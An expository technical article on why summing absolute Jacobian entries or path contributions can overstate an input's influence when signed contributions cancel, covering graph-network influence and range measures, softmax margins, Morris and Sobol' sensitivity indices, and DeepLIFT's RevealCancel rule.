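# Why absolute Jacobian sensitivity can mislead when positive and negative contributions cancel

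## Derivatives, Jacobians and the difference between net and gross sensitivity

Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives to explain what a trained model, usually a neural network, does with its input. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when something that feeds into it changes slightly. An *attribution* is a number that expresses how much an input or a component accounts for an output. Researchers use attributions to find out which words, pixels or neurons a prediction depends on. Attributions are often calculated from positive and negative terms, and some methods drop the signs before adding the terms. The resulting score can be large for an input that has no effect on the output.

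An input x can affect an output through two intermediate quantities whose effects cancel, as when a = x, b = x and f = 3a − 3b. Raising x by 1 adds 3 to f through a and subtracts 3 through b, so f is always 0. A *contribution* is one signed term in the sum that makes up a derivative, and here the contributions are +3 and −3. Their sum, the *net derivative*, is 0 and gives the actual first-order change in the output. The sum of their absolute values, the *gross sensitivity*, is 6. A method that ranks inputs by gross sensitivity would list x as a strong influence on f, even though changing x never changes f.

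The 6 is arithmetically correct, and it reflects the fact that each route from x to f can affect f. If an experimenter held b constant, for example, f would change at a rate of 3 with respect to x. But the 6 does not give the change in f when x changes and the rest of the function runs as usual.

### From one derivative to a table of them

When a function has several inputs, a partial derivative gives the rate of change for one of them while the others stay fixed. Parr and Howard (2018), in *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning*, work through f(x, y) = 3x²y, whose partial derivatives are 6xy with respect to x and 3x² with respect to y. Together, these form the gradient of f, (6xy, 3x²). A second function, g(x, y) = 2x + y⁸, has the gradient (2, 8y⁷). Stacking the two gradients as rows gives the *Jacobian*, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input,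 at one input point. At x = 1, y = 1, its rows are (6, 3) and (2, 8). At x = 2, y = 1, the first row becomes (12, 12) and the second does not change. An *absolute Jacobian score* is an influence measure that sums the absolute values of such entries, or of products of them. Several published methods use one.

A partial derivative holds the other variables fixed. In f = 3a − 3b, the partial derivative with respect to b is −3, which describes what happens when b changes and a does not. A change in x cannot produce that situation, because whenever it changes b it also changes a. Parr and Howard illustrate the problem with y = x + x². A change in x affects y directly, at a rate of 1, and through the square, at a rate of 2x. Counting only the route through the square gives 2x, but the derivative is 1 + 2x. The contributions add even when the function is a product. For y = x · x², they are x² and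 2x², which sum to 3x², the derivative of x³.

The same rule applies to a whole network. A *path* is a chain of units from an input to an output, and its contribution is the product of the derivatives along it. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is the sum of these products over all paths. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) trace this formula to Bauer (1974) in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the version for ordinary layered networks, where the derivative at each step is a weight times the slope of the unit's activation function. In the example, the path through a contributes 1 · 3 and the path through b contributes 1 · (−3).

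Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's gradient, works backwards from the output and keeps one subtotal per unit instead of listing every path. A network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths from a single input to a single output, but the amount of computation grows only with the number of connections. The gradient that a software library returns is a net figure, because any cancelling between paths has already happened inside the subtotals. As Du and colleagues point out, the aggregate no longer shows whether a few paths dominate it.

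Gross sensitivity over paths takes as little computation as net sensitivity. The absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, so the same backward pass gives the gross total if each local derivative is replaced by its absolute value. The code for the two quantities differs by a single operation, which may be part of why they are easy to confuse.

The *directional derivative* is the rate at which the output changes when several inputs move together in a given direction. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) defines it as the limit of (f(w + δv) − f(w)) / δ as δ shrinks to zero, where w is the current input and v the direction. For a differentiable function, it equals the sum of the partial derivatives, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. If a and b in f = 3a − 3b are free inputs rather than copies of x, the directional derivative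 is 3 in the direction (1, 0), 0 in the direction (1, 1) and 6 in the direction (1, −1).

Attribution methods use these quantities. Du and colleagues interpret the gradient counterfactually, as giving the best linear estimate of how the output would change if the input moved a short distance in direction v. In practice, researchers mostly move one coordinate at a time. Ancona and colleagues call methods of this type local and distinguish them from global methods, which estimate a feature's effect relative to a baseline value. Their example is a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, whose inputs are two investments. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10. If the first investment is 100 units and the second is 1, multiplying by these amounts gives global attributions of 105 and 10, so the first investment now has the larger attribution. Features can have attributions of opposite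 sign under either type of method.

This analysis holds only to first order. If the derivative is 0 at a single point, we can conclude only that x has no first-order effect there. For example, the derivative of x² is 0 at x = 0, but a step of 1 in either direction changes the output by 1. In the example f = 3a − 3b, x has no effect at all because the net derivative is 0 at every point.

### How far apart the two totals can be

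Let P be the total of the positive contributions and N the total size of the negative ones. The net derivative is P − N and gross sensitivity is P + N. It follows that

|Σc| ≤ Σ|c|,

where c runs over the contributions. The gap between the two sides is exactly twice the smaller of P and N. They are equal when P or N is zero, in other words when all the nonzero terms share a sign.

Dividing the left side by the right gives the *net-to-gross ratio*. It is 1 when nothing cancels, 0 when everything does, and undefined when every contribution is zero.

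| Contributions | Net derivative | Gross sensitivity | Net-to-gross ratio | Gross over absolute net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | infinite |
| +3, −2 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| +3, +2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The pair (+3, −3) has the highest gross sensitivity of the three, even though it is the only one with no net effect on the output. The other two pairs both have a gross sensitivity of 5, but one changes the output five times as fast as the other.

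The last column is included because papers define cancellation differently. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) decomposes trained networks into paths and defines "cancellation" as gross over absolute net, the reciprocal of the ratio above. Numerical analysts call this quotient the condition number of a sum, a measure of how much small errors in the terms can distort the total. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses one minus the net-to-gross ratio. A reported cancellation of 1 therefore means no cancellation in the first paper and complete cancellation in the second, so comparing figures requires checking each paper's formula.

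A low ratio of net to gross sensitivity can arise by chance. If n contributions have similar sizes and independent random signs, gross sensitivity grows in proportion to n, but the net derivative typically grows only as the square root of n. For 10,000 terms of size 1, the expected absolute net is about 80, so the ratio is near 0.008. A ratio near 0 over thousands of paths therefore shows that gross sensitivity is a poor guide to the net effect, but it is not enough to show that training built two pathways to offset each other.

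### Before the sum or after it

The effect of an absolute value depends on where in the calculation it is taken. Saliency maps, an early attribution method for images, take the absolute value of the finished partial derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Ancona and colleagues leave the method out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. However, only the sign is lost, so a finished derivative of −5 becomes 5 and a finished derivative of 0 stays 0. Squaring a finished derivative also removes the sign and changes the scale, but it still leaves a derivative of 0 unchanged.

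Taking the absolute value of each term before adding prevents cancellation. For f = 3a − 3b, the coefficients sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 6. Whether that 6 is an artefact depends on what the terms are, and interpretability methods sum over at least four different things.

The artefact is clearest in sums over paths, where the input and output are fixed and the function adds the terms, but gross sensitivity counts changes that cancel before they reach the output. The gross total also depends on how the function is written. If a = b = x, both f = 3a − 3b and f = 1003a − 1003b equal 0 for every x, but gross sensitivity is 6 for the first and 2006 for the second. Splitting paths more finely can raise the total but never lower it, and merging them can lower it but never raise it, so a gross figure means little without the level of detail at which it was computed. A net figure of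 0, however, can hide active paths whose effects cancel, which is why one of the rules in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) treats positive and negative terms separately.

For input features, the gross total, which is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, is the largest directional derivative available when no input moves faster than one unit. If a and b can move independently within that limit, the largest possible rate of change in f is 6, in the direction (1, −1). This is a correct worst case, but it misleads readers who take it for the typical case, especially when the inputs are correlated and the data seldom or never move in the worst direction. The total also depends on the units, because measuring a in centimetres instead of metres makes its partial derivative 100 times smaller.

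Across output channels, the signed sum is usually more misleading than the absolute sum. Let a single input x drive two outputs, y₁ = 3x and y₂ = −3x. The derivatives add to 0 even though both outputs respond to x, because their sum is the derivative of y₁ + y₂, which may not be a quantity of interest. Adding absolute values avoids this false zero. In *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019) sum over both paths and outputs. Their method learns which variables in a data set depend on which, using a neural network for each variable that outputs the parameters of its distribution. They multiply absolute weights along every path, add over paths, and then add over the network's outputs. A total of zero guarantees that no output depends on the input. They state the implication in that direction only, and f = 3a − 3b shows why the reverse fails, since its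 paths cancel and leave no dependence while the total is still positive. This error comes from adding absolute values over paths, not over outputs.

Later steps, however, do combine some outputs. A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. If there are only two scores and x raises each at a rate of 3, the signed and absolute sums are both 6, but the probabilities do not change. Only the derivative of the probability, which is zero here, correctly measures the effect of x on it.

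Averaging signed derivatives over data points can hide sensitivity. The derivative of x² is +2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1, so the signed mean over those two points is 0, which would suggest that x is irrelevant, while the mean absolute value is 2. Kramár and colleagues address this problem in attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of what would happen if a component's activation were replaced by its value on another input. They take the absolute value of the estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging, so that a component's positive effects on some pairs don't cancel its negative effects on others. Because they take the absolute value only after computing the full estimate for a pair, a pair with an estimate of zero still contributes zero. However, they define a component's true contribution with the absolute value taken after averaging, and the two quantities can differ greatly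 when the component's effects have mixed signs.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives a related argument for unsigned aggregation. The sign of a gradient-based explanation can depend on how strongly the method perturbs the input, so signed explanations made at different strengths may cancel when added. The paper favors squared gradients unless a method deliberately uses the sign.

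The opposite advice applies to training, because an optimiser adds the gradients from many examples and uses the sum to update each weight. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh and colleagues (2022) study methods that use gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced a prediction. Some weights receive large gradients from individual examples but hardly move because those gradients largely cancel. The paper's cancellation ratio divides the summed gradient sizes, scaled by the learning rate, by the distance the weights moved, so it is again gross over net. Yeh and colleagues conclude that weights with a high ratio may be a poor basis for influence estimates. Measuring the gross part during training requires processing one example at a time, which *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) calls infeasible for current models. That paper instead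 estimates the ratio from a single saved checkpoint.

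## How absolute Jacobian scores are built and why they are used

Absolute Jacobian scores are an established tool in research on graph neural networks, which are models that make predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite each other or atoms in a molecule. Each item is a node with a list of numerical features. Each layer of the model replaces a node's features with a transformed mixture of its own features and those of its neighbours, so after k layers a node can depend on nodes up to k links away. Researchers use the scores to find out how much a node depends on each node within that distance.

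### Influence between the nodes of a graph

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, measure the influence of a node y on a node x with an *influence score*. They take the Jacobian of x's final features with respect to y's input features and add up the absolute values of its entries:

I(x, y) = Σ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of x's i-th final feature with respect to y's j-th input feature. Dividing each score by the total over all nodes gives the *influence distribution* of x. If y scores 6, z scores 2 and every other node scores 0, then y has 75% of the influence on x and z has 25%.

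Absolute values are used partly because signed scores do not normalise well. Signed scores of 3 and −2 would give "shares" of 300% and −200%, and scores of 3 and −3 could not be normalised because their total is 0. Absolute values also ensure that if I(x, y) is 0, every entry of the Jacobian is 0, so no final feature of x has a first-order response to any feature of y. A signed sum can be 0 even when the entries are not. For example, a Jacobian with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has a signed sum of 0 and an absolute sum of 4.

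Xu and colleagues define the score in words using absolute values, but the formula beneath the definition multiplies the Jacobian by a vector of ones on each side, which adds the entries with their signs. For the matrix above, the formula gives 0, while the verbal definition gives 4. In a later proof in the same paper, they write the score with absolute values, so they probably intended the verbal definition.

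Each entry of a Jacobian is a net derivative, so it already accounts for cancellation between paths. The score then adds the absolute values of these entries over pairs of features, so effects from different pairs cannot cancel. This sum is calculated as if the features of y could vary independently, and it counts changes in two features of x even if a later layer subtracts one from the other.

Xu and colleagues used the score to explain why graph networks often get worse as they get deeper. They studied networks in which each layer averages over neighbours, and assumed that every path through the network's units is active with the same probability. From this they derived that the influence distribution of a k-layer network matches, in expectation, the distribution of a k-step random walk from x. In a densely linked part of a graph, such a walk soon spreads almost evenly over all the nodes,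 so a node's final features contain little information specific to it. In a tree-like part, the walk stays local for much longer, so no single depth suits both parts.

Heat maps of influence in trained networks looked similar to the random-walk distributions. Xu and colleagues then designed a network that lets each node combine the outputs of several layers. On Cora, a set of linked scientific papers, their best version had six layers and reached 89.6% accuracy, versus 88.2% for a standard two-layer network. The gain is modest (the standard deviations over three data splits were 0.5 and 0.7 points), but studying influence scores did lead to a design that worked.

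### The range measure and its axioms

Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, wanted to test whether benchmarks with a reputation for being "long-range" really require information from distant nodes. They began with linear maps and one feature per node, so that the output at node u is Σ_v L_uv x_v. Here L_uv is the weight from v to u, and d(u, v) is the distance between the two nodes, for example the number of links on the shortest route. They asked for a non-negative number ρ_u, the range at u, with four properties:

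- **Locality.** Interactions received by other nodes add nothing to the range at u.
- **Unit interaction.** If u simply copies the value at v, its range is d(u, v).
- **Additivity.** The ranges of two disjoint maps add up. Two maps are disjoint if no pair of nodes has a nonzero weight in both.
- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying a map by a number α multiplies its range by |α|.

Only one measure has all four properties:

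ρ_u(L) = Σ_v |L_uv| d(u, v).

The proof splits any linear map into a sum of single interactions, each of which copies one node's value to another and multiplies it by a weight. These interactions are disjoint, so by additivity the range of the map is the sum of their ranges. By locality, only the interactions that end at u count. By homogeneity, the weight factors out of each remaining term as |L_uv|, and the other factor is d(u, v) by the unit-interaction property.

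The theorem assumes an absolute value as part of homogeneity rather than deriving it from more basic principles. Without homogeneity, the sum of L_uv² d(u, v) would also qualify. Additivity puts the absolute value inside the sum. Without additivity, the measure could be |Σ_v L_uv d(u, v)|, which lets nodes with opposite weights cancel before the absolute value is taken.

Additivity must be restricted to disjoint maps. Otherwise it would apply to L and −L, whose sum is zero and has a range of 0. Homogeneity gives L and −L the same range, so every L would have a range of 0. With the restriction, weights of 3 and −3 on the same pair of nodes cancel before the range is calculated, while weights of 3 and −3 on two different source nodes both count in full.

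None of the four properties refers to the data, which matters if two source nodes vary together. Suppose the output at u is x_u + 3x_v − 3x_w, and v and w are both ten links from u. The range is 30 + 30 = 60. If v and w have the same value in every example, the output always equals x_u. The map that returns x_u therefore agrees with this one on all the data, but its range is 0. The range of 60 is right for an experimenter who changes v alone, but it is not evidence that the model gets any information from ten links away, because inputs in real data are often not independent.

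The range also grows with the number of interactions, so Bamberger and colleagues mostly use a normalised version that divides ρ_u by Σ_v |L_uv|. This gives an average distance weighted by absolute influence, which is 60/7, or about 8.6 links, in the example above. Their second uniqueness theorem applies to this version and replaces additivity and homogeneity with a rule that the range of αL¹ + βL² is the average of the two separate ranges, weighted by |α| and |β|.

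As worded, however, that rule contradicts itself. Suppose u receives twice the value of a node at distance 1 plus the value of a node at distance 4. The rule gives (2 · 1 + 4)/3 = 2 if the 2 is treated as a coefficient, but (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 if the doubled interaction is treated as a single map with a coefficient of 1. The formula itself gives 2 and is a sensible definition. The contradiction disappears if the rule applies only to maps with the same total absolute weight.

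To measure a neural network, Bamberger and colleagues apply the formula to its Jacobian at a given input. When nodes have several features, they sum the absolute values over all input and output features. The normalised range is then the average distance under the influence distribution of Xu and colleagues. The uniqueness theorems cover only one feature per node, so the axioms do not require this sum over features.

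Bamberger and colleagues first tested the measure on a synthetic task with a known range of 1.33. The measured range of trained networks approached that figure as they became deeper and more accurate. On a benchmark for labelling image regions, networks that pass information only between neighbours had ranges of about 2 to 3 links, while models with global attention (which lets any two nodes interact directly) reached about 10 and performed better. On two benchmarks for predicting peptide properties, the local networks had ranges of about 1 and the attention models performed worst.

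On one of the peptide tasks, an attention model called GPS had a range of about 19 links, close to the average distance of 21 between nodes in those graphs. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that the model spread its attention almost evenly and was learning a global average. A long range therefore did not show that the task needed distant information, so they interpret range together with performance.

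Another reason for caution about the peptide figures is that Bamberger and colleagues measured the range of the node features just before the network pools them into one prediction for the whole molecule. If a distant atom raises one node's feature and lowers another's, the two effects may cancel in the pooling, but both count toward the range. Bamberger and colleagues also define a measure for whole-graph outputs, based on absolute second derivatives, but it required too much computation for these models.

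### Output channels and the softmax

Classifiers have a similar problem at the last step, where the softmax function converts the raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂),

and its derivative with respect to an input x is p₁p₂(dz₁/dx − dz₂/dx). Only the difference between the logits matters. Suppose that p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.3, that an input x raises both logits at a rate of 1, and that another input w raises z₁ and lowers z₂ at the same rate.

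| Input | Effect on z₁ | Effect on z₂ | Absolute sum | Signed sum | Effect on z₁ − z₂ | Effect on p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| w | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.42 |

The absolute score is 2 for both inputs, although x has no effect on the probability. For x, the path through z₁ contributes +0.21 to the derivative of p₁ and the path through z₂ contributes −0.21, so they cancel. Adding the signed derivatives over logits is worse, because it gives 2 for the irrelevant input and 0 for the relevant one. Subtracting one logit from the other, as the softmax in effect does, and then taking the absolute value of the difference's derivative fixes the problem.

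The problem also arises outside constructed two-class examples. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so the logit gradients can take almost any form without changing the classifier's behavior. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how to exploit this by modifying an image classifier so that its logits depend strongly on units at one corner of the final pooling layer. The modification changes attributions calculated from the logits but not the network's probabilities.

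Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients in ordinary networks look meaningful even though training does not determine them. They hypothesize that the logits implicitly model how likely an image is for each class, and their experiments on small images support this. If they are right, a logit gradient can look convincing while reflecting something other than how the model tells classes apart. They recommend that tests which delete pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy, not only the change in a logit.

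When the model is confident, however, p₁p₂ is close to 0, so derivatives of probabilities make every input seem unimportant. At p₁ = 0.999, the effect of w on the probability falls from 0.42 to about 0.002, although w still changes the difference between the logits at a rate of 2. The derivative of that difference, called the class margin, removes the shared shift and doesn't shrink as confidence grows.

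*Reachability Is Not Enough* (Bianchi, 2026) measures what it calls the realised range of a graph network using the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest competing logit. A node's influence is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to that node's features. The realised range is the smallest distance that contains a given share of the total influence, such as 90%. A shift common to all the logits does not change this measure, but two distant nodes with opposite effects still both count, because the lengths are added over nodes.

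Some inputs, such as the type of an atom, cannot change by a small amount. For these, Bianchi replaces the input with other values that the task allows and averages the absolute change in the score, instead of using a derivative. The two measurements can disagree when the response is curved. If the score is x² and the input changes from −1 to 1, the score does not change, even though the derivative at each end has an absolute value of 2.

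Bianchi also changes inputs to test whether models use distant information correctly. In one task, a network had to copy a label from one marked node to another along a path. Four types of network learned to do this at distances of 2 to 10 links. At 15 links, their accuracy fell to about 20%, which is chance level for five classes, even though their architecture allowed information to travel 20 links. Where accuracy fell, changing the source label no longer reliably changed the prediction to match.

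In a test on real molecules, Bianchi paired atoms with identical local surroundings and asked which had the larger charge. An attention model called GRIT was right 69% of the time when given the whole molecules and 50% when given only the matching surroundings. The 19-point gain is direct evidence that distant atoms helped, whereas a long range alone would not be. Range is also a poor measure of accuracy. When Bianchi reran two trained models with less precise arithmetic, their errors grew but their ranges hardly changed.

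The gross total is the right quantity for some problems, such as bounding rounding error. When a computer adds large terms that cancel, the small errors made in adding them remain. This is why a standard bound on the relative error of a computed sum, given by Bianchi, is proportional to the sum's condition number.

### Averaging over data points

The strongest reason to use absolute values is that derivatives of opposite sign cancel in a signed mean over many inputs. For example, the derivative of f = x² is negative below 0 and positive above it. With x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean derivative is (f(1) − f(−1))/2 = 0, which depends only on the endpoints. The mean absolute derivative is 1, because f falls by 1 and then rises by 1, a total change of 2 over an interval of length 2.

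Engineers and statisticians met this problem long before it arose for neural networks. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) proposed a way to find the few important inputs among the many in a slow computer simulation. The method scales each input to run from 0 to 1 and divides that range into levels. At a randomly chosen point, it raises one input by a fixed step Δ, keeps the others unchanged, and divides the change in the output by Δ to get an *elementary effect*. Repeating this at many points gives a set of elementary effects for each input, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.

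A large μ indicates an important input. A large σ indicates that the input's effect varies because the response is curved or the effect depends on other inputs. Each simulation run can contribute to two elementary effects, so R random starting points and n inputs require only R(n + 1) runs, or 1,010 runs for ten starting points and 100 inputs.

However, μ can be close to 0 if an input raises the output in some places and lowers it in others. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) therefore introduced μ*, the mean of the absolute elementary effects. According to its documentation, the R function *morris* computes each elementary effect, takes its absolute value, and then averages the results. Analysts commonly plot σ against μ*, as *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings*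 (2025) notes.

With its input rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, the parabola becomes f = (2t − 1)². With four levels and a step of 2/3, the two possible elementary effects are −4/3 and +4/3. Their mean μ is 0, while μ* and σ are both 4/3. An analyst who ranked inputs by μ alone would have discarded t, but one who also checked σ would have noticed that something was wrong.

Cancellation can also happen inside a single step, and μ* cannot undo it because each elementary effect is already an average of the signed derivative over the step. For the stretched parabola, a step of 1 goes from one end to the other, so the elementary effect and μ* are both 0. As the step shrinks, μ* rises to 4/3 for a step of 2/3 and about 1.8 for a step of 1/3, and it approaches 2, the mean absolute derivative. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) lists this as one of two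 main drawbacks of Morris's method, since a large step misses any variation on a smaller scale.

Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, replaced the finite steps with derivatives. They proved that μ* approaches the mean absolute derivative as the steps shrink and the number of points grows, and they studied the mean squared derivative, ν, alongside it. Squaring allows a link with variance. The *total sensitivity index* of an input is the share of the output's variance that involves the input, alone or in combination with others. If D is the variance of the output and the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

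total sensitivity index ≤ ν / (π²D).

To prove this, Sobol' and Kucherenko split the function into a part that depends on the chosen input and averages to 0 over it, and a part that does not depend on that input. The second part does not affect the derivative. By a classical inequality, the mean square of a function that averages to 0 on the unit interval is at most 1/π² times the mean square of its derivative. They apply this to the first part, average over the other inputs and divide by D to get the result.

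The bound means that an analyst can safely discard an input with a small enough ν. A small signed mean doesn't justify discarding an input, because for the parabola it is 0 even though the input accounts for all of the variance. Derivatives also take little computation. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, the reverse method of differentiation, of which backpropagation is an example, gives the derivatives for all inputs with at most 4 to 6 times the computation needed to evaluate the function once.

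We can conclude much less from a large ν. Sobol' and Kucherenko give a function of four inputs in which the first two have the same total sensitivity index, 0.289, but ν is 1.22 for the first and 3.26 for the second. The second input's ν is larger than those of the other three combined. The output depends on the second input through a fifth power, which is steep near the ends of the interval and nearly flat elsewhere, and squaring the derivative gives the steep parts a lot of weight. Sobol' and Kucherenko conclude that these measures can identify unimportant inputs but can rank the important ones wrongly.

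The signed mean is still worth keeping. Kucherenko and Iooss describe a lower bound that uses it, for independent inputs with a normal distribution. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, and with w for the mean derivative,

w²/D ≤ total sensitivity index ≤ ν/D.

Both bounds equal the correct value of 1 for f = x, but they are 0 and 2 for f = x². The difference between ν and w² is the variance of the derivative over the data, so the bounds are far apart when the input's effect varies widely across the data. A large w shows that an input matters and which way it tends to push the output, but an input with w near 0 may or may not matter.

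### The order of operations

A score that adds over paths and averages over data should add the signed contributions at each data point, take the absolute value of the sum, and then average. A reasonable score for one input and one output should be 0 if the output has no first-order response to the input anywhere in the data, and positive if it responds over some part of the data. Let f = 3a − 3b + x², where a and b are both copies of x and x is again spread evenly between −1 and 1. The three terms contribute 3, −3 and 2x to the derivative at each point, and f simplifies to x². The table compares three orders of calculation for f and for its two parts, 3a − 3b and x².

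| Order of steps | 3a − 3b | x² | Whole function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add contributions, average over data, take absolute value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add contributions, take absolute value, average over data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take absolute values, add contributions, average over data | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Averaging before taking the absolute value misses the effect of x², and taking absolute values before adding the contributions gives 3a − 3b a nonzero score even though it has no net effect. The middle row is correct in every column. Its rule is to add the signed contributions at each input point, take the absolute value, and then average over points. This score is 0 only when the net derivative is 0 throughout the data, because an average of non-negative numbers is 0 only if practically all of them are 0. Squaring instead of taking the absolute value preserves this property, so ν follows the rule too.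 The three results never decrease from the top row to the bottom.

Within one input point, all signed contributions that combine before the output of interest should be added before taking the absolute value. For a classifier, this means subtracting the logits first. If several outputs matter separately, each should get its own absolute value. If several inputs move together in a known direction, the directional derivative should be used because it adds their signed effects. The estimate that Kramár and colleagues average over pairs of prompts follows this rule. Scores that multiply absolute weights along paths do not, and unsigned influence in the attribution graphs of language models can overstate a net effect for the same reason.

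The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters in the random-walk theorem of Xu and colleagues. Their proof averages the signed Jacobian over the random activity of the units, but their definition uses the absolute Jacobian for one state of the network. Suppose each walk between two nodes involves two paths through the units, with weights of +1 and −1, and each path is active half the time, independently of the others. The average Jacobian is 0, so the proof cannot normalise it. The average absolute value is 0.5 for a node that one walk reaches and about 1.09 for a node that four equally weighted walks reach. The random-walk distribution would give the second node four times the influence of the first. The absolute score gives it only about 2.2 times as much, because contributions from different walks partly cancel inside each Jacobian entry.

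## Cancellation between paths inside a network

The two paths in f = 3a − 3b cancel at every input. In most neural networks, paths cancel at some inputs and not at others, because a unit's slope can change with its input. The ReLU, a common example, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### A network that computes a minimum

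The function

f = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

is a small network that computes the smaller of its two inputs. If i₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs the excess, i₁ − i₂, and subtracting it from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₁ is smaller, the ReLU outputs 0 and f equals i₁.

At i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, the output is 3. The input i₁ affects the output through two paths. The direct path contributes +1. On the other path, the derivative is 1 into the ReLU, 1 across it and −1 from there to the output, so this path contributes −1. The net derivative with respect to i₁ is 0, and its gross sensitivity is 2. The input i₂ has only one path, which contributes (−1) · 1 · (−1) = +1, so its net derivative and gross sensitivity are both 1. Gross sensitivity would rank i₁ above i₂, although a small change in i₁ has no effect on the output and a small change in i₂ changes the output by the same amount.

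However, i₁ still affects the output. If i₁ falls from 5 to 1, the output falls from 3 to 1. The output stays at 3 until i₁ reaches 3. Below that point the ReLU is off, only the direct path is active, and the derivative is 1.

The gross sensitivity would be 2 even if i₁ had no effect on the output, so it did not detect the effect that the net derivative missed. If we replace the ReLU with a unit that outputs its input unchanged, the function becomes i₁ − (i₁ − i₂), which equals i₂ everywhere. At (5, 3) this network has the same path contributions as the original, but changing i₁ never affects its output. We therefore cannot distinguish the two networks by their derivatives at that point, but we can by lowering i₁ below 3, which changes only the original network's output.

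### How RevealCancel divides the credit

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* uses the minimum network to motivate a rule in its method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and divides the difference in the output among the inputs. With a reference of (0, 0), the minimum rises from 0 to 3, so the contributions of i₁ and i₂ must add up to 3.

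DeepLIFT's simpler rule for a ReLU, Rescale, multiplies each contribution to the unit's input by the same factor, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Here the ReLU's input rises by 2 (5 from i₁ and −3 from i₂) and its output also rises by 2, so the factor is 1. After the final subtraction, i₁'s contribution is 5 − 5 = 0 and i₂'s is 3.

The *RevealCancel* rule instead handles the positive and negative parts of the ReLU's input separately. It measures the effect of each part with and without the other, and averages the two results:

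- Adding the 5 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5 without the −3, and from 0 to 2 with it. The average is 3.5.
- Adding the −3 has no effect without the 5, and lowers the output from 5 to 2 with it. The average is −1.5.

Now i₁ receives 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and i₂ receives the other 1.5. These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a participant's effect over every order in which the participants could join. For the minimum itself, raising i₁ first changes nothing and then raising i₂ adds 3, while in the opposite order raising i₁ adds the 3.

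Researchers disagree about whether an equal split is better. *Learning Important Features* treats the Rescale result as misleading because it obscures that both inputs matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced *integrated gradients*, which average each partial derivative along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiply it by the change in that input. On the line from (0, 0) to (5, 3), i₁ is always larger than i₂, so its derivative is always 0 and i₂ receives all the credit. They also discuss the minimum, and call preferring this result over the equal split "somewhat subjective". The results differ because integrated gradients raise the inputs together in proportion, so i₁ never limits the output, while the equal split comes from raising them one at a time, in which case whichever rises second limits the output.

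RevealCancel can also assign importance to noise. Suppose a unit activates only when its total input exceeds 10, and it receives +12 and −5. The total is 7, so the unit stays off and Rescale gives both inputs a score of 0. RevealCancel gives them +1 and −1, because the +12 alone would have activated the unit.

Both effects appeared in tests on simulated DNA. One task was to detect whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns, which resembles taking a minimum. Integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit. RevealCancel corrected this when applied to the network's fully connected layer, but applying it to the earlier layers as well made the scores noisier. Another test erased up to 20% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel was the best of the tested methods at choosing which pixels to erase.

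### Contributions of whole paths

RevealCancel separates positive from negative inputs at each unit but does not give a score for each path. Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, does. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, with α running from 0 to 1. The contribution of a path from input x through units with activations A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ to output y is

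C = (x − x′) ∫₀¹ (∂A₁/∂x) · (∂A₂/∂A₁) · … · (∂y/∂Aₖ) dα,

where x′ is the baseline value of x. In other words, the method multiplies the derivatives along the path at each point on the line, averages the products over the line, and multiplies the average by the change in the input. In practice it uses a finite number of points, such as 64.

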